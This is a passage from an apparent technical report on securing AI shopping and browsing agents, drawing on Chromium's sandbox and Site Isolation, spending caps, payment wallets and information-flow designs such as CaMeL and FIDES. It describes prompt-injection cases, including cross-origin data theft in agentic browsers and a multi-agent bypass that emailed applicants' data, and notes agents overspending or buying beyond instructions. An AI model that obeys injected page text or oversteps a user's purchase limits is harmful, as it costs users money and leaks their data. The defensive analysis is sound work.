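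Even after such an attack, the attacker shouldn't be able to reach the user's files, install lasting malware, or record what the user types in other programs. But in the original design, an attacker who controlled the renderer could act as any website and read every site's cookies and all the saved passwords. Barth and colleagues accepted this because stricter separation would have broken too many existing sites.

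Chromium's handling of file uploads shows how a browser can grant a privilege without trusting the renderer. When a site requests a file, the browser process opens a file picker, and the user's choice gives the renderer access to that file. A compromised renderer can therefore upload only the files the user picked.

To estimate the benefit of Chromium's sandbox, Barth and colleagues examined 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in one year. Of these, 54 let an attacker run arbitrary code. If Chromium had contained the same flaws, 38 of the 54 (about 70%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have limited the damage. The researchers acknowledge that counting flaws is an imperfect measure of security.

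After building the sandbox, its developers discovered a flaw in the renderer that let a page request content from addresses it should not have been able to read. The browser process refused the requests for files on the user's computer but carried out those for other websites, because the sandbox was designed to protect only the files.

### One site per process

The same-origin policy is the browser's rule that content from one origin cannot read or change content from another. In the 2008 design, the renderer enforced this rule, so an attacker who controlled the renderer could bypass it. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome moved much of the enforcement out of the renderer. Each website gets its own renderer process. When a renderer requests data, the browser process checks its own records for that renderer's site, because a hijacked renderer may misreport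 it.

Site Isolation assumes that the attacker controls the renderer of the site the user is visiting. The attacker can reach everything belonging to that site, but the browser process still withholds other sites' cookies, saved passwords and most of their page data. The protection has gaps for resources that pages can load from other sites, such as images and scripts, and between addresses under the same registered domain, which count as one site. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome isolates all sites by default on desktop computers, but on Android it isolates only those the user logs into.

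Reis and colleagues also had to deal with Spectre, a class of attacks that exploit how processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. A script could use Spectre to read any data in its own process, even if the browser had no flaws. Browser makers first tried to block the attacks by giving scripts less precise clocks and changing how the browser compiled scripts. New variants kept appearing, and the compiler changes slowed some programs by up to 15%. Site Isolation instead keeps other sites' data out of a script's process, on the assumption that the script may read everything there.

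Site Isolation let Chrome restore precise clocks and remove the compiler changes it had made to defend against Spectre. It increased memory use by 9% to 13%, and pages took at most 2.25% longer to appear. As with Spectre, no single patch removes injected instructions, and new variants keep appearing. Chrome's experience suggests that a structural control can remove restrictions as well as add them, because developers no longer have to suppress every behavior an attacker might exploit. That requires keeping valuable data away from the attacker, which was easier for browser tabs than it is for an agent's task.

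### Chromium's Rule of 2

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* turns the same assumption into a test that programmers can apply before they add a feature. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, it dates from 2019. A piece of code should have no more than two of these properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input.
- It is written in an unsafe language, such as C++, in which a programming mistake can let the input corrupt the computer's memory.
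- It runs with high privilege.

Chrome's Rule of 2 treats code that processes untrustworthy input in an unsafe language as if it contained an exploitable flaw, even if nobody has found one. Programmers can sandbox the code so that an attacker who exploits the flaw gains little. They can also rewrite it in a safer language, which removes most flaws of this kind, or accept input only from a source whose identity the browser can prove. Chrome's security team generally refuses new features that combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege, although some older code still breaks the rule.

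Another way to comply is to convert the input into something simpler. A sandboxed process can turn a complicated image file into a plain grid of pixels, so that the more privileged process handles only the grid. Even if the image hijacks the sandboxed process, the attacker can do little with a grid of pixels. The conversion protects the browser from the file, but it doesn't check whether a photograph of a running shoe shows something the shop actually stocks.

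### The model as the agent's renderer

The language model in a browsing agent is like the renderer in a browser. Both process untrusted web content, and both are too complex for anyone to prove them free of exploitable errors. By this analogy, developers should assume that a page has taken over the model and keep money and private data behind a smaller program that enforces its own limits, as the browser process does.

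Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* requires developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. It follows that "Models cannot be used to sanitize data", because a model that reads a hostile page may pass the attack on in its summary.

Taken strictly, the guideline also means that approval from Chrome's User Alignment Critic doesn't prove an action is safe, because the planner whose actions the Critic checks has read the page.

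One way to satisfy the Rule of 2 is to rewrite a component, such as an image decoder, in a safer language. Agents lack an equivalent remedy because nobody knows how to build a language model that can't mistake page text for a command. The remaining choices are to restrict what the model reads or what it can do.

### Meta's rule for agents

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Chromium's rule to these choices. It also draws on what Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

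- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta drops unsafe language from the list because it regards injection as an unsolved weakness of every language model. It also splits high privilege into two properties, the information the agent can access and the actions it can take.

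One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that reads the web [A] and fills in forms [C]. Its developers would keep it away from private data by running it in a separate browser where the user isn't logged in to any site. Another is a travel assistant that reads the web [A] and holds the user's personal details [B]. It asks a person to confirm every reservation or deposit, and opens only web addresses from trusted sources.

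An agent buying the running shoe needs all three properties because it reads shop pages, has the user's card and address, and places an order. Meta says such an agent should not work autonomously, and that a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

Splitting the errand into two sessions would only partly solve this problem. If one session looked for the shoe without access to the card, and a new session paid at the address the first one found, an injected instruction on a review site would reach an agent with no card details to give away. But the paying session still has to read the shop's checkout page, so it has all three properties again. And if the first session believed the "official outlet" on page B, it would pass on the fake shop's address.

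Meta lists mistakes by the agent among the things its rule doesn't prevent, and warns that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. A user who approves the $89 payment to the fake shop loses the money even though everyone has followed the rule.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tests whether browsers with built-in agents preserve the separation between websites. According to the University of Washington's report on the study, a person using an ordinary browser moves information between sites themselves, for instance by copying a bank account number from one tab to another. An agent that sees what the person sees can also move that information, and a page may be able to control what it moves.

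The researchers tested seven products on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. Their main test used a page containing a frame from another site. The same-origin policy stops the page's own scripts from reading the frame. The researchers wanted to see whether the agent would read it, which could let an instruction on the page get the agent to hand over the frame's contents.

| Browser and agent | Finding |
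|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | The researchers carried out a full theft of data from another origin |
| Chrome with Gemini | The conditions for the attack were present |
| Claude for Chrome | The conditions were present; the researchers warn against this agent in particular, because as a browser extension it can run its own scripts in pages |
| Perplexity's Comet | The conditions were present |
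| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | More limited agents with stronger security |

In the three products where only the conditions for an attack were present, the attack would work if an injected instruction got past the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy in these browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. The browser's code used to enforce this boundary whatever a page contained, but now the boundary depends on a model's judgment. Adding an agent can therefore weaken a structural control that people already rely on, even if nobody changes the control itself.

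Some agents could also read passwords that the browser shows as dots, and some met the conditions that would let an attacker act on other sites in the user's name or plant material in the chatbot's memory.

The attack works only if the site in the frame allows other sites to display it and has fairly loose cookie settings. It can also work in the other direction, with a hostile advertisement stealing from the page around it. The Chrome result may be out of date, because Google released auto browse, which limits the origins the agent can use, at about the time of the tests.

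Google, Microsoft and Brave sent the researchers thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. A company that receives many reports has to set priorities, which may explain the decision. But assume-compromise design starts by supposing that an attack has succeeded. Barth and colleagues didn't wait for someone to hijack Chromium's renderer before asking what a hijacked renderer could reach.

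Documentation for some agents suggests that few such limits exist. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that Perplexity had documented no sandboxing or other containment for Comet beyond its defenses against injection, and that Comet works without further approval once the user starts it. Perplexity may have protections that it hasn't published. Trail of Bits, a security firm that has demonstrated data theft in agentic browsers, recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, 2026). Chrome's origin sets are one attempt to do this.

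The stronger security of Brave, Edge and Firefox makes them less useful. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, the most restrictive browsers give the agent only limited information about a page, in a fixed format. Such an agent can summarize a review of the running shoe, but it would struggle to buy the shoe.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Websites seldom need each other's private data, so one same-origin policy can serve every user and every visit. An agent's task often has to cross that boundary. Parker gives the example of collecting ingredients from a recipe site and filling a shopping cart on another, and says that a compromised agent with no restrictions would effectively bypass Site Isolation. The right boundary depends on the task, so someone has to set a new one for each request. For the running shoe, least privilege still includes the power to pay a shop that nobody has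 chosen yet.

The agent also doesn't fit on either side of Chromium's division between the browser process, which Barth and colleagues trusted to act for the user, and the renderer, which they trusted only to act for the web. An agent reads web content like a renderer, but it clicks and types on the user's behalf. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* treats a forged click as an attack when the click would grant a website extra powers. But an agent's job includes clicking for the user, so its clicks have to count as the user's.

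The analogy is weakest when the attacker deceives the agent without giving it instructions. A sandbox works because a hijacked renderer has to request something it isn't allowed to have, such as another site's cookie, and the browser process can detect this from its own records. An agent deceived by the "official outlet" label requests a purchase it is allowed to make, a shoe for less than $120. The request differs from a legitimate one only in who owns the shop, and the browser has no record of that.

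The browser is therefore not compromised when a user buys from the fake shop. The renderer displays the page correctly, and the shop reads no other site's data. Even a perfect sandbox would allow the purchase. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat could create false confidence in the whole system.

### What browsers do about deceptive sites

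Barth and colleagues excluded phishing from the goals of their architecture. In phishing, a dishonest site poses as an honest one, usually to get the user's password. Chromium dealt with it through separate features. The address bar emphasized the site's domain name, and the browser showed a full-page warning before opening a known phishing site. It also showed an extra indicator for companies whose legal identity a certificate authority had checked. Chrome moved that indicator from the address bar to a menu in 2019.

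These features all depend on somebody recognizing the deception. The browser compares an address with its blocklist exactly, but the list contains only sites that someone has already detected, so it protects a user only if the site was listed before the visit. The attacker in Barth and colleagues' threat model begins with a $5 domain that isn't on the list. Warnings work only if people heed them. Chrome now also uses an AI model on the user's device to scan pages for scams, which is model-level skepticism on behalf of a person instead of an agent.

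Browser engineers made assume-compromise design routine, but they still use fallible detection against most deceptive sites. The main exception is the login page, where a structural control can stop the attack even if the user believes everything on the page.

### How a passkey defeats a look-alike login page

A password works for anyone who has it, on any page that asks. A passkey replaces it with a pair of cryptographic keys, and the login works like this:

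1. When the user creates a passkey at the real shop, their device generates a private key and a matching public key. The private key stays on the device or in the user's password manager, which files it under the shop's domain. The shop stores the public key.
2. At the next login, the shop sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The browser checks that the domain for which the page wants a passkey fits the address it actually loaded. If not, it refuses.
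4. The user approves, usually with a fingerprint or PIN. The device signs a message with the private key, and the signature covers the challenge and the page's origin, which the browser supplies.
5. The shop uses the public key to verify the signature, and checks that the challenge and origin are its own.

A criminal might copy the shop's login page at a similar address. If the fake page asks for a passkey for its own domain, the device has none. If it asks for the real shop's passkey, the browser refuses because the addresses don't match. The criminal could also forward a challenge from the real shop, but any signature made on the fake page would contain the wrong origin, so the shop would reject it.

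Passkeys don't require the user or the agent to notice that a page is fake. Even a person who is completely fooled can't give the passkey away, because there is no secret to type. The browser decides whether the passkey can be used based on the address it loaded, which nothing on the page can change.

Chromium's browser process uses its own record of a page's address to decide which saved passwords the page may receive, so it won't fill a password saved for a real shop into a look-alike page. But users can still type the password there themselves.

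Passkeys rely on the browser to report the correct origin, and a hijacked browser process could report a false one. They also help less if the shop still accepts passwords, because the fake page can ask for the password instead. They protect only the login, so once the user is logged in, an injected instruction can misuse the session without the key. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point, that a valid credential may let someone into a system without determining which actions they are authorized to take.

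### Why a fake shop needs no stolen credential

A passkey lets the browser confirm that a site is the one where the user registered. This depends on an earlier visit to the right site, which a first-time customer has not made. A fake shop could even offer its own passkeys, which would correctly confirm at each login that the user had returned to the same fake shop.

A criminal who runs a fake login page also has to use the stolen information at the real shop to get into the user's account, so the real shop can reject a signature with the wrong origin. The shop on page B is only trying to collect $89. The whole sale happens on its own site, so the brand it imitates never receives a message that it could refuse.

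Binding the payment card to one shop, as a passkey is bound to one domain, would help only in part. The fake shop couldn't use the card number at other shops. But if the user or the agent had chosen the fake shop as the one the card works for, the $89 payment would still go through, and the card's $120 cap wouldn't stop it either.

To reject the "official outlet" label the way a browser rejects a fake login page, code would need a trusted record of which addresses belong to the brand and which shops it has authorized. The certificate behind a secure web connection shows only that the site controls its domain, which is also true of a fake shop, and Barth and colleagues' $5 budget already included a certificate. A certificate that verifies a company's legal name is harder to get, but it doesn't show which brands the company may sell. Some brands list their authorized retailers on their own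 sites, but browsers have no standard way to check a shop against such a list. Such a check would also turn away honest shops that resell the shoes without the brand's approval.

The passkey's method carries over to shops the user already knows. Code could let the agent buy only at origins where the user has an account, and a look-alike site would fail the comparison however convincing its page was. But when the user asks for the running shoe at the lowest price from any shop, the best offer may come from a shop the user has never dealt with, and the origin check has nothing to compare it with.

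## What spending caps and merchant allowlists stop and what they let through

A browser has no record showing whether a new shop is genuine, but a user can still limit how much the agent pays, how often and to whom. Each limit gives a narrow guarantee, which is clearest when stated as the most the user can lose while the limit holds.

### Caps, locks and lists as bounds

A per-purchase cap limits the size of each purchase but not the number of purchases. With a $120 cap, a page that tricks the agent into 30 purchases can cost the user up to $3,600.

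A spending cap of M per period limits the loss over T calendar periods to T × M, but the full cap becomes available again as soon as a new period starts. On cards that businesses issue through the payments company Stripe, daily and monthly periods start at midnight UTC, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. With a $120 daily cap, a fraudster could take $120 just before midnight and another $120 just after.

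A single-use card stops working after one payment. If it also has a limit of P, nobody can take more than P through it, no matter how many people learn the card number. Locking a card to one merchant or an allowlist restricts who receives the money but does not limit how much, so the user also needs a cap.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of P per purchase | No payment exceeds P | Something else limits the number of payments |
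| Cap of M per period | Payments in one period total at most M | The issuer counts each payment in time |
| Single-use card with limit P | Payments through that card total at most P | The agent can't get new cards freely |
| Card locked to one merchant | Only that merchant receives money | The user or agent chose an honest merchant |
| Merchant allowlist | Only listed merchants receive money | Whoever wrote the list chose well, and listed marketplaces police their sellers |

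The card issuer, or a processor working for it, enforces most of these limits by declining charges. Stripe lets issuers restrict the amount, the country and the category of business, and it is testing restrictions by merchant ID with selected customers. *Card controls*, a help page from the payments company Checkout.com, describes similar limits, such as €500 a month at food businesses. None of these limits depends on which items are bought.

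A browser can also enforce an allowlist by refusing to open any address not on it, as Chrome does under an administrator's policy. The issuer's list stops payments to unlisted sellers, while the browser's list also stops the agent from typing the user's phone number into an unlisted seller's form.

Even an issuer's cap isn't exact. Stripe warns that merchants can add tips and fees later, which may push the total over the limit, and that a payment may take up to 30 seconds to count toward a cap. Several charges made within that time might all go through. If the business sets no limit, a new Stripe card defaults to $500 a day, which permits $15,000 over 30 days.

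### Link's agent wallet

Browsing agents can already pay through Link, Stripe's payment wallet. Link has more than 300 million users, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, although agents still make only a small number of card purchases.

The agent finds the product, fills the cart and sends Link a spend request with a maximum amount. The user has 30 minutes to approve it with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan. Link doesn't accept a password, to make sure that a person is approving. After approval, Link gives the agent a one-time card and never passes on the user's real card number.

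Under Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, an agent that needs more money than the user approved has to ask again, and it can't use the same card number twice. Apart from late fees, the user can lose at most the sum of the amounts they approved. Stripe also sets limits that users can't raise, and these can apply per transaction, per day and over 30 days.

The $120 the user mentioned is not one of these limits. The agent proposes the amount, so if it asks for $150, the payment goes through unless the user notices at the approval step. Honest requests can also exceed the listed price. In one of Stripe's examples, an agent buying trail running shoes listed at $120 requests $131 to cover $11 in shipping.

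Link calls the user's approval "only an approval of the proposed spend amount" and holds the user responsible even if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed them. For an ordinary card payment, the agent supplies the seller's name and web address, along with an explanation of at least 100 characters that the user reads before deciding. An agent that believes page B will also describe the shop as an official outlet in that explanation. With two other payment methods, Link identifies the seller itself, so the agent can't mislabel it, but the seller's identity doesn't show whether the brand has authorized it.

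It is unclear how tightly Link ties a one-time card to the seller the user approved. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes credentials restricted by amount, currency and merchant, but the merchant-ID limits in Stripe's card-issuing product are still in private testing.

Link may also loosen the approval step. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertises a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget, but the company's help pages still required approval for every purchase in late November 2026. An approved budget would cap the agent's spending, but the user wouldn't review individual purchases beforehand.

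Two other schemes build more of the limits into the payment. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* describes a single-use payment token restricted to one merchant and one checkout session, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* goes further and treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. If the user won't be present at checkout, they sign constraints in advance, and ordinary code has to check the purchase against them.

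Under AP2, the company that supplies the payment credential checks the constraints on the payment, such as the budget, and the merchant checks the constraints on the goods. The merchant's check helps when a confused agent tries to buy the wrong thing from an honest shop, but not when the shop is fake, because the shop would then be checking its own sale.

### The running shoe under each limit

Page B's fake outlet charges $89, so the payment goes through under a $120 cap. The shop could charge the full $120 if the user approved that maximum. The limits matter more for later charges, because the shop now has a card number. The table shows the most it could take if nobody noticed and it charged the card as often as the limit allowed.

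| Only limit on the card | Most the fake shop could take over 12 calendar months |
|---|---|
| $120 per purchase | No maximum |
| $120 per month | $1,440 |
| Single use, up to $120 | $120 |
| Allowlist that omits the shop | $0 |

If the agent obeys a deceptive page and gives away the details of a one-time card, the thief can spend at most the approved amount, and only if they use the number before the real shop does. Stripe advises developers to write the card number to a file, because a number printed in the agent's output can remain in the model's context and in logs.

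Page C's shop is genuine. If its shoe costs $105, the first month of the pre-ticked membership brings the total to $116.99, which is under $120. The shop then charges $11.99 a month, well under a $120 monthly cap, and after a year the membership has cost $143.88. A $120 cap would block the first payment only if the shoe cost more than $108.01, and the user would then learn of the membership by accident.

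A single-use card pays the first $11.99 and declines the other eleven payments, saving $131.89. But declining a payment doesn't cancel a membership. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), users accept that transactions made by their agent legally bind them, so the shop could still claim that the user owes the money. Some kinds of Link credential may not stop renewals. Stripe gives buying a subscription as an example use of its Link Pay Token, which completes the payment step on supported sites.

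An allowlist stops page B unless someone has listed the fake shop. It doesn't stop page C, whose genuine shop may well be listed. It also doesn't stop a third-party seller on a listed marketplace from selling a counterfeit of the shoe for $89, because the browser opens a permitted site and the issuer pays a permitted company.

### Harms that remain within the limits

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which sellers may advertise high quality and deliver low quality, and the buying agent learns the truth only after paying. The buyer's gain is the value of the product minus its price. A bad purchase therefore costs the user

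loss = price − value of what arrives

A spending cap limits only the price. If page B's shop sends nothing, the user loses the full $89. If it sends a counterfeit worth $30 to the user, the loss is $59. In both cases the loss can't exceed the cap, because what the user receives doesn't have negative value.

An unsafe product can do harm far greater than its price. A $15 pack of pills with the wrong dose could put the user in hospital, and a faulty phone charger could start a fire. The $120 cap would not limit either loss. Caps are weakest against this kind of harm because cheap goods pass them most easily.

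| Harm | Cap per purchase | Cap per month | Single-use card | Merchant allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop that delivers nothing (page B) | Loss up to the cap | Loss up to the cap each month | One payment at most | Stops it if the shop is unlisted |
| Counterfeit or wrong goods | Loss up to the cap | Loss up to the cap each month | One payment at most | Doesn't stop dishonest sellers on a listed marketplace |
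| Many small losses | No limit on the total | Limits the monthly total | Stops repeat charges, not new purchases | Stops only unlisted sellers |
| Recurring charges (page C) | No protection below the cap | No protection below the cap | Stops renewals | No protection at listed shops |
| Personal data typed into a form | No protection | No protection | Protects only the real card number | Protects on unlisted sites if the browser enforces the list |
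| Steering toward worse products | Limits the price paid | Limits the monthly total | No protection | No protection on a listed site |
| Harm to health or safety | No protection | No protection | No protection | Only as good as the listed sellers |

Small losses add up without breaching a limit. If an agent makes ten purchases a month from shops that add an unjustified $2 fee, the user loses $240 a year. The caps also apply to each user separately, so they don't limit a fraudster's total earnings. A fake shop that takes $89 from each of 1,000 users collects $89,000, and every payment is within its cap.

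Personal data is a separate problem because a shop needs some of it to deliver the shoes. When a user connects an agent to Link, Stripe may share the user's name, email address, phone number, billing address and shipping address with the agent. The agent types these into a fake shop's order form as a normal part of the purchase, and a refund of the $89 doesn't get them back. Users can also let an agent read their bank account data, which a deceptive page could then try to obtain.

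### Evidence of losses within the limits

Agents are already losing money this way, but there is no published rate. Some payments executives told the Wall Street Journal that they see more returns and more fraud, including purchases from fake stores that never deliver, when agents buy than when people buy for themselves. Mint gives neither figures nor the executives' names. Mastercard's chief executive said in autumn 2026 that the numbers were not yet significant overall, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

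Banks have warned of similar losses. In *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, Revell (2026) reported that a coalition of global banks thinks shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. ConsumerAffairs names NatWest and Bank of America among them and says the banks also worry about purchases that go beyond the shopper's instructions. Banks have to handle the resulting disputes, which gives them reasons to press for stricter rules. Their warning shows which problems they expect, but not how often those problems occur.

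The evidence on steering is better. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested buying agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mock shopping site with eight products, and shuffled the products' positions between trials. The agents had systematic preferences that a seller could exploit.

The researchers also had a second model play the seller. It received a screenshot of the site, one product's features and its competitors' market shares, and rewrote that product's description to appeal more to the buying agent. The researchers told it not to invent features. A seller who does this isn't lying, and the price and merchant stay the same, so the change wouldn't trigger any payment control.

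Those three models date from 2025, but steering still works on newer ones. In the CAVEAT experiments, a sponsored slot was enough to make GPT-5.6 Sol buy an inferior product in most runs. An allowlist would not have changed this, because every run used the same marketplace.

Marketplaces may have little reason to prevent steering. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market of six sellers, one platform and one shopping agent. The platform decides how much sellers' bids count in its ranking, and the sellers decide how much to manipulate their descriptions. A user who puts such a platform on an allowlist relies on a company that may profit from the ranking that misleads the agent.

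Other agents can also steer an agent's choices. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which customers' agents deal with restaurants' agents. Researchers can use it to compare psychological persuasion, fake credentials and injected instructions. Persuasion or fake credentials could lead a customer's agent to choose a worse restaurant that is on the allowlist, at a price within the spending cap.

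*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reviews this research and cites a study in which agents negotiating with each other overspent and agreed to unreasonable deals. The overspending is an argument for caps, because a card issuer can refuse a payment over budget without using a model, whatever the agent agreed to. According to the review, though, most of these studies test whether agents keep to explicit limits such as a budget. There is less evidence about preferences that users never put into numbers, which a cap can't protect.

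### What a strict list costs

An allowlist that blocks the fake outlet also blocks every honest shop that isn't on it. If an unlisted small shop sells the genuine shoe for $95 and the cheapest listed shop charges $118, the user pays $23 more even though there was no fraud to prevent, and the small shop loses a sale.

Merchant allowlists favor businesses that people already know. A new shop needs sales to become known, but it can't sell to agents until it is on their lists. This disadvantage grows as people delegate more of their shopping to agents. If a payments company or an AI developer keeps the list, it can also charge merchants for a place on it.

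A merchant allowlist can remain small, as it did with OpenAI's first shopping feature, Instant Checkout. The feature launched in late 2025 and charged merchants 4% of each sale. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026), few merchants adopted it, partly because of the fee, and it was prone to errors. OpenAI retired it in March 2026. Visa's later arrangement lets ChatGPT pay at potentially any merchant that accepts Visa, with approved merchants as one safeguard alongside spending limits and approval steps. Instant Checkout's failure doesn't prove that users reject strict lists, because the fee and the errors may explain it better than the narrow choice of shops does.

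Large retailers don't always accept agents either. Amazon blocked purchases by Muse, Meta's assistant, in September 2026, and United Airlines said in November that it would keep personal AI assistants from booking tickets. Walmart said it would allow them. A short allowlist of well-known companies could therefore leave the agent with few places to buy.

A list of business categories is less restrictive than a merchant allowlist. An issuer can set a card to work only at shoe shops, which allows small honest shops but also any fake shop registered as a shoe shop. Category limits are more useful for keeping an agent away from goods that could injure someone. A user who never wants an agent to buy medicine can block pharmacies. But categories apply to businesses rather than products, so the agent could still buy pills from a general marketplace.

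### Whether the remaining harms require judgment

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, gives an example of a purchase that meets every stated condition and is still useless. An agent books a connecting flight that fits the user's specifications but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never said they had to be able to make the connection, because that is obvious to any traveler.

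The general argument has three steps:

1. A user's purpose includes conditions that nobody writes down.
2. Code outside the model enforces only conditions that someone has written down in terms it can check, such as an amount, a payee or a date.
3. So a purchase can satisfy every limit and still harm the user, and only judgment about that particular purchase can prevent this.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third needs a qualification, because people can turn some unwritten conditions into rules once they notice them. An airline site can refuse connections that are too short. According to the vendor Eco, AP2 allows rules on recurrence, and a rule against recurring payments would stop page C's renewals. But no one has a similar rule for whether a shop is an authorized outlet, whether a pill contains what its label claims, or whether a product is a poor choice for this user.

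People can judge shops and purchases for the agent. Whoever puts a shop on an allowlist judges it before the agent reads any of its pages. A person can also judge a purchase when deciding whether to approve the payment, or later when deciding whether to refund it. If approvals or refunds covered the remaining harms, users would have less need of a skeptical model.

Refunds cover some of the losses that caps and allowlists let through. Link considers requests within 120 days and refunds up to the price or $500, whichever is less. It accepts claims about duplicate charges, fraudulent charges and payments the user didn't approve, but not cases where the agent picked a product, merchant or option the user didn't intend.

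Page B could fall under either rule. The shop is fraudulent, but the user approved the payment and the agent chose the merchant. Link decides such cases one by one. It tells users to contact Link about a wrong charge, the merchant about goods that never arrive, and the agent's developer about a bad choice by the agent. For page B, the merchant is the fraudster, but Link offers to review a case if the merchant hasn't replied after 48 hours.

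The user can also dispute the payment with their bank, but that may be harder if an agent made the payment. Mint reports that some banks plan to tell customers that authorizing an agent is equivalent to handing their card to a relative or friend. Visa told the Los Angeles Times that it will ask, as usual, whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks to the merchant and its payment processor.

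AP2's signed records could help a buyer who receives the wrong shoe. The merchant signs the contents of the checkout, and the payment is tied to that signed version, so the buyer could prove what the shop had offered. They would still need evidence of what was in the parcel.

Even a generous refund policy helps only with losses that the user notices. A shopper will notice that the shoes never came but may miss a good counterfeit, a $2 fee or a better shoe that the agent never considered. Refunds also can't undo an injury or recover personal data, and they shift the financial loss to a bank, a wallet provider or an honest merchant.

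Human approval comes early enough to prevent harm, but it depends on what the person sees. On page C it could work well, because a user who expects a $105 shoe has reason to question a request for $116.99. Stripe's approval screen can also show a list of items, so an agent that included the membership would make the problem plain. But the list is optional, and an agent that missed the ticked box may leave the membership out.

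On page B, the user gets no such warning from the price, and the agent's explanation repeats the false claim. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to review the seller before authorizing an order, and passes on the Federal Trade Commission's advice to search for the seller's name with words such as "scam". These checks could expose the fake shop, but the user would have to do research that they had asked the agent to do. A user who approves several purchases a week is likely to skip it.

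## Extending information-flow designs from injected instructions to false claims

Spending caps and merchant lists check only the payment. Information-flow designs, another kind of structural control, also track the information that led to it. Code outside the model records which values came from the user and which came from a web page, and it blocks an action that depends on values from a source not trusted for that action. Researchers developed these designs to stop injected instructions like the one on page A. Their guarantees are strong against those instructions but much weaker against false claims like the one on page B.

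### Two models and a controller

The simplest design keeps the model that decides apart from the model that reads. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divided an assistant into three parts:

- A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside content.
- A quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools.
- A controller, which is ordinary software, runs both models and carries out the actions.

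Willison assumes that outside content may take over the quarantined model, so the controller never passes that model's text to the privileged one. If the user wants a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes it and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR2. The privileged model receives only the name, which it can use to have the controller show the summary to the user. Willison makes an exception when the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them.

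He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

### CaMeL tracks where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, points out a gap in this design. Suppose the user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

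The DeepMind system, CaMeL, checks the address as well as the steps. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, which a special interpreter runs. The interpreter attaches capabilities to every value, which are tags that record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their history. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks that tool's policy. For example, the policies might always permit reading the latest email but permit sending one only to a trusted recipient. If the address came from an email and isn't already known, the interpreter can ask the user.

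The DeepMind researchers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and update the policies, and frequent approval requests still wear users down.

The tags also help only while they stay attached. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent put text from a database into the instructions it wrote for another, which treated them as its user's. A command planted in the database then got the second agent to email job applicants' data to an outsider. In a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted values through a separate channel. A shopping agent that tells a payment agent in plain words to pay "the official outlet" would lose the record of where that phrase came from in the same way.

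### Integrity and confidentiality labels in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, reduce a value's history to two labels. Their system at Microsoft, FIDES, marks integrity as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality as public (L) or secret (H). When the agent derives a new value from others, the new value takes the more restrictive label. With ⊔ standing for this combination:

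T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted page is untrusted. A more detailed version of this labelling replaces the secret label with the set of people who may read a value. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. *SPA* (2026) traces these ideas to two older computer security models, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity.

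Two rules cover most tool calls. An action with consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if trusted information alone led to the call and set its critical values. Data leaves the system only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

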